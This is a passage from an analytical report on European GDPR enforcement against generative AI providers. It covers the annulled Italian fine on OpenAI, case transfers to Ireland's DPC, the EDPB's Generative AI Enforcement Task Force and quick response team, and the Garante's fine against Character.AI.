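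The gap is a real risk, but the judgment does not make it inevitable. In Opinion 8/2019 the Board said that the pending case itself moves to the new lead authority and continues there, which implies that the new authority can decide it. ADVANT Nctm therefore expects the DPC to deal with the Italian allegations. But the opinion is only guidance, and an Italian court cannot order the DPC to act. The Garante had also sent the DPC only the files on matters it considered unfinished. The risk will remain until the DPC either rules on conduct that ended before the move or declines to.

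The Garante may appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's supreme court, but no appeal was known as of late November 2026. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) ends with the annulment.

### France, Spain, Germany and Poland

None of the other investigations has produced a known penalty. As of March 2026, no authority except the Garante had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period, according to a Cross-Border Data Forum article. The article includes a first-hand account of a call shortly after the Italian fine, in which an official from another country said their authority's decision on OpenAI was ready and should appear very soon, but it had still not appeared fifteen months later.

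Some of these cases are probably now with the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC). The Ordinary Court of Rome noted that other authorities had declined competence over the same breaches and sent the DPC all their files, but it did not name those authorities. It is unclear which of the French, Spanish, German and Polish authorities transferred their cases, and whether any of them dropped theirs.

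The difference matters most to people who complained, because the GDPR entitles them to learn the outcome. Spain's authority opened its investigation on its own initiative, so it could end it without having to inform any complainant. The Polish case began with a complaint from Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher, about false biographical details, and the French authority had at least five complaints.

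The transfers show that several authorities shared the Rome court's view or were content to act on it, but an authority can also give up a difficult case to avoid the work. They therefore support the court's reading less strongly than the court and ADVANT Nctm suggest. The court treated them as confirmation, and ADVANT Nctm considers them worth "more than a thousand arguments".

### A Dutch complaint sent to Dublin

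The Dutch access complaint that the DPC closed without a ruling shows what such a transfer looks like in practice. The dates come from the record that the Data Protection Commission drew up:

- **17 June 2023:** A person in the Netherlands asks OpenAI for all their personal data used in training, the legal basis for using it, and the names of the third parties that supplied or received their data.
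- **4 October 2023:** Dissatisfied with the reply, they complain to the Dutch authority.
- **2 April 2024:** The Dutch authority sends the complaint to the DPC.
- **25 September 2024:** The DPC writes to OpenAI.
- **16 October 2024:** OpenAI sends a copy of the data it holds and general information about training. The complainant objects the next day that their data is still not easily accessible.
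- **4 November 2024:** OpenAI explains the limits of what it can search.
- **9 May 2025:** The DPC records the complaint as resolved and withdrawn.

OpenAI's search for the complainant's email address had found nothing, but this did not rule out other mentions of the complainant in its training data. OpenAI also promised to filter the complainant's verified personal data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account. But a filter for known identifiers can also miss passages that mention someone in another way, and the promise did not cover models that OpenAI had already trained.

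The DPC considers complaints of this kind particularly suitable for amicable resolution because they have an obvious solution. A shop that forgot to send a customer their file can simply send it, but OpenAI had said that it could not fully do what the complainant asked. A ruling would have been useful to everyone else in the same position. The case does not settle the dispute about earlier conduct. The DPC handled a request made eight months before OpenAI's move, but a failure to give access arguably continues until the company provides it, so even the Garante might have transferred such a case.

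### Supervision without a ruling

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) deals with AI companies mainly by talking to them before they launch a product. Its September 2026 report, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, describes this work as voluntary and distinct from formal inquiries. Companies bring their plans and risk assessments, and the DPC tries to get problems fixed during design.

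The DPC dealt with about 180 AI products and services in this way between 2021 and 2025, and OpenAI was among the companies involved (Data Protection Commission, 2026). Most of these engagements ended in recommendations. The DPC says it secured significant improvements on legal basis, transparency, data minimisation and the protection of children. The Italian decision also covered three of those four subjects, but a recommendation does not establish whether a company broke the law. The announcement mentions no formal inquiry into OpenAI, and as far as is publicly known the DPC has not opened one.

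Informal pressure can still achieve a lot. The Cross-Border Data Forum cites Meta, which agreed in June 2024 to pause training on Europeans' public posts after talks with the DPC. It resumed almost a year later with clearer notices, easier ways to object and more technical safeguards. In August 2024, the DPC went to the Irish High Court over X's use of public posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. These interventions changed how people's data was used faster than the Italian fine did, though neither produced a ruling that other companies would have to follow.

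The DPC now expects more cases about AI agents, which act on a user's behalf in other apps (Woollacott, 2026, *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*). It issued a warning about them on 4 December 2026. The *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (Data Protection Commission, 2026) said that several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their agents or similar tools could reach. People who message an agent's user are unlikely to know that the agent can read their messages. The DPC said that such training does not comply with the GDPR and that the companies had committed not to do it. Several also gave commitments on sensitive data, such as health data, and talks on this continue.

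This is a much firmer legal position than the taskforce took on web scraping. But the statement doesn't name any companies, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI was involved or check whether a particular company keeps its promise. The DPC says it will take further regulatory action where necessary.

A new EU regulation on cross-border GDPR procedure, adopted in November 2025 and applicable from April 2027, may speed up the lead authority's work. Lead authorities will normally have 15 months to submit a draft decision, with up to 12 more in complex cases. Both of noyb's complaints against OpenAI have been with the DPC for longer than 15 months. The regulation will also set common rules for admitting complaints and hearing the parties, and it will provide for early resolution, which is how the Dutch complaint ended. According to PPC Land, critics of the draft feared it would slow cases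 down by adding about ten types of procedure. Deadlines could at least make it harder for a case to get lost between authorities, provided one of them accepts the case as its own.

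## From ChatGPT to generative AI at large, 2025 and 2026

On 30 January 2025 the Garante ordered the Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek to limit their processing of Italian users' data. It had used the same kind of provisional measure against OpenAI in March 2023. Foo (2025) of Reuters reports that the Garante acted because it lacked information about how DeepSeek used personal data. Authorities in France, the Netherlands, Belgium, Luxembourg and other countries were also questioning DeepSeek about the data it collected.

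DeepSeek had no EU establishment and therefore no lead authority, so each regulator could investigate it alone and reach its own conclusion, as had been the case with ChatGPT two years earlier. The Board already had a taskforce for this kind of problem, but in January 2024 its members had voted to limit it to ChatGPT.

### The reversal of 11 February 2025

The members discussed DeepSeek at their next plenary, twelve days after the Italian order. According to the minutes, the EDPB's *102nd Plenary meeting* (2025), the Chair first asked each authority what it was doing about the company. Italy described its order, and others said they were looking into the matter. One authority mentioned several complaints by noyb about transfers of personal data to companies in China. Another said that developing AI is compatible with the GDPR in principle, and cited the Board's recent opinion on AI models.

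The members then agreed to extend the ChatGPT taskforce to "AI enforcement" and to make it the forum for coordination on DeepSeek. They also decided to create a quick response team for urgent and sensitive matters. The minutes record no vote on either decision.

The Board's explanation for the change is vague. *Clarity in action* (2026), the EDPB's annual report for 2025, attributes the extension to rapid advances in AI, but AI was also advancing rapidly in January 2024, when the majority refused. Foo attributes the decision to the concerns about DeepSeek, and the order of the discussion in the minutes supports this.

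OpenAI's move to Ireland probably made the decision easier, because a taskforce limited to ChatGPT then had much less to coordinate. DeepSeek presented the members with the same problem that OpenAI had before the move. The minutes do not show how individual authorities reasoned, so it is impossible to tell which of them changed their minds and why.

The Board announced that it had widened the scope of the ChatGPT taskforce, although the headline described this as creating "a task force on AI enforcement" (EDPB, 2025). The Board's Chair, Anu Talus, said in the announcement that the taskforce and the quick response team would coordinate the authorities' actions and help them deal with AI's complexities. A spokesperson told Reuters that several authorities had already started actions against DeepSeek and that more might follow.

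### A taskforce for companies without a lead authority

The mandate that the members adopted on 13 March 2025 was narrower than "AI enforcement", which could have covered almost any use of AI, including credit scoring and facial recognition. According to the EDPB's *103rd Plenary meeting* (2025), one member proposed changing a point in the draft to refer to "generative AI", and nobody objected. The proposed new name for the group was the Generative AI Enforcement Task Force.

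The second limit matters more. The taskforce's coordinator explained that exchanges should focus on cases that fall outside the one-stop-shop because the controller has no establishment in the EU or the wider European Economic Area (EEA). The coordinator also said the taskforce would prepare a report on its work, but the minutes give no date for it.

The wider taskforce therefore concentrates on companies without an EU establishment. OpenAI had none in 2023 but has one now, so the taskforce has little reason to discuss ChatGPT. Members could still raise a case about OpenAI, because the focus does not exclude other companies. The minutes do not cover what was to happen to the unfinished national cases about ChatGPT's launch, when OpenAI had no EU establishment.

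This division of work makes sense because the one-stop-shop already requires authorities to cooperate on companies that have a lead authority. A voluntary group is most useful for companies without one, such as DeepSeek. The experience with OpenAI also helps in such cases, since the shared questionnaire of 2023 would suit almost any chatbot company.

The drawback is that the taskforce doesn't cover some of the most widely used products. OpenAI, Meta and X all deal with the DPC, and other authorities can influence how it treats these companies only through the formal procedure. That procedure gives them a say once the DPC drafts a decision, but not in its informal talks with AI companies. A regulator in Madrid or Oslo could have asked about those talks in a regular forum on generative AI, but the March mandate makes this less likely.

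A company can also move outside the taskforce's focus during an investigation by opening a main establishment in the EU. The taskforce could help its members compare evidence before then, but could not keep their cases going afterwards.

### The quick response team

The second body created in February 2025, the quick response team, is meant to let authorities reach each other quickly when something urgent and sensitive happens, while the taskforce exchanges information about investigations over months or years. A member who helped draft the proposal told the March plenary that the aim was to support one another and "present a united front".

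Specific cases had prompted the idea, but the team was not to do substantive work on them. Nor is it confined to AI, although the Board announced it together with the taskforce. The members agreed on these rules:

- each authority decides who represents it, with a maximum of two people;
- authorities keep all their powers, and need not interrupt a national procedure to inform the team;
- the pilot lasts six months, after which the members discuss whether and how to continue.

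One authority warned that the team should not replace the Board's existing channels and asked for a clear line between them. This was sensible, because the GDPR already has an urgency procedure. It lets an authority that would normally have to work through the one-stop-shop take measures on its own territory for up to three months. The authority can then ask the Board for an urgent opinion or binding decision if it thinks final measures are needed. The quick response team's work has no such legal effect. At most, the team can ensure that authorities learn of each other's orders before the press reports them.

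That would still have been useful in March 2023, when the Garante restricted ChatGPT and the Board discussed the case only two weeks later. But the team started slowly. Most members wanted to use a messaging app, possibly alongside email, and the choice had to wait for a data protection officer's assessment. By 8 July 2025, almost five months after the decision to create it, the team was still not running. The EDPB's *107th Plenary meeting* (2025) records that the Board's secretariat then proposed starting with email, and the members agreed.

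If the team started that month, its pilot ended around January 2026. The minutes of the main plenaries from February to June 2026 contain no decision on whether to continue it. The pilot's outcome is therefore unclear, as is whether any authority ever used the team in an emergency.

### Little public trace of the work

The taskforce's work is only slightly better documented. In its annual report, the EDPB describes the group as a platform for exchanging information on generative AI investigations, with the exchanges concerning entities without an establishment in Europe. It also mentions coordinating what authorities tell the public about enforcement. The passage names no company or case and mostly describes the group's purpose, so it is weak evidence of how much the taskforce did in 2025.

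The description also omits one of the three tasks that the Board set in January 2024, identifying issues that need a common approach, perhaps only because the passage is short. But the Board has since pursued common positions on generative AI mainly through its expert groups, which draft guidelines for all companies, whether or not they have an EU office. The EDPB (2026) planned guidelines on data scraping for generative AI in its work programme for 2026–2027, and published a draft in July 2026. It also planned guidelines on the urgency procedure and joint guidelines on how the GDPR fits with the AI Act, the EU's law on AI systems.

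The same work programme mentions neither the Generative AI Enforcement Task Force nor the quick response team. It refers only to creating taskforces "when necessary" for cases that require cooperation. Both bodies may still exist. The Board also keeps a separate internal programme, which may contain the taskforce's plans. When the Board adopted the public programme in February, its members wanted more time to agree on priorities for the internal one (EDPB, 2026). The Board adopted the internal programme unanimously in April (EDPB, 2026).

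Plenary minutes are also a poor guide to what a working group does. The Board removes passages from them that could harm ongoing investigations, and plenaries were a small part of the more than 500 meetings its secretariat organised in 2025. In May 2026 the EDPB (2026) adopted internal best practices to make its expert groups and taskforces work better, but the minutes do not mention any particular taskforce.

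The missing report is harder to explain by confidentiality, because the original taskforce published its findings while most of the national cases were still open, 13 months after the Board created it. The wider taskforce does not appear to have published anything in the almost 21 months since March 2025. It had no deadline, but companies and complainants still cannot see whether the authorities agree on how to treat a provider outside the EU. The next scheduled chance for members to discuss such a report is the EDPB's last plenary of the year, on 15 and 16 December 2026 (EDPB, 2026).

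A shortage of staff may be part of the reason. When the EDPB (2025) discussed national enforcement strategies in October 2025, several authorities named AI as a priority, and many said they lacked resources and were receiving more complaints. In February 2026 some added that they were receiving more complaints written by AI. Authorities under this pressure have more reason to share the work on a foreign chatbot, but fewer staff available to coordinate it.

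The Board has done more visible work on training. In October 2025, 50 participants from 24 countries attended a course on AI and how to audit it, where staff of the French authority and the European Data Protection Supervisor described their own audits of AI models. The Board had also published an outside expert's report on the privacy risks of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and how to reduce those risks. Authorities investigating companies in China or California can use this help whether or not the taskforce is active.

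Authorities also raise generative AI issues directly in the plenary. The EDPB's *Final Minutes 121st meeting* (2026) record that in June 2026 Spain's AEPD presented a report on third-party trackers in generative AI services. These trackers are code that lets outside companies, such as advertisers, follow what users do. The AEPD had not yet received complaints about them but expected some. The other members took note of the report, and the minutes mention no referral to the taskforce.

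### DeepSeek and Character.AI

The DeepSeek cases were the first test of the wider taskforce, and there is no public evidence that it led the authorities to a common result. In 2026 Christakis and Monga still described the investigations as pending. The Garante issued its order in January 2025, before the taskforce took on its wider role, so the order cannot be attributed to that role.

A later Italian case had a clearer outcome. On 9 July 2026 the Garante announced a fine of €158,000 against Character Technologies, the American company that runs Character.AI. Users, some of them minors, create virtual characters and chat with them. According to the news agency Radiocor, the Garante had opened the inquiry on its own initiative. The Garante found that the company gave people inadequate information and was late in assessing the risks to their data and appointing an EU representative. It also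 found problems with the protection of minors and age checks.

The late appointment suggests that Character Technologies had no EU establishment. Under the GDPR, only companies without one must appoint a representative, who serves as a contact for authorities and the public. Appointing a representative does not give a company a lead authority, which would explain why the Garante could decide the case itself less than four months after the Rome court had annulled its fine against OpenAI for lack of competence. Radiocor does not state where the company was established, so this is an inference.

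If the Radiocor report is correct, Character.AI was the kind of case that the March 2025 mandate describes. But the report does not connect the fine with the taskforce, and the Garante did not need the Board's help to impose it. The Garante had raised similar failings against OpenAI before the taskforce existed. The new fine was about 1% of the one it had imposed on OpenAI, and it binds only Character Technologies. Other authorities that investigate the same service may use the Italian findings, but they are free to disagree with them.
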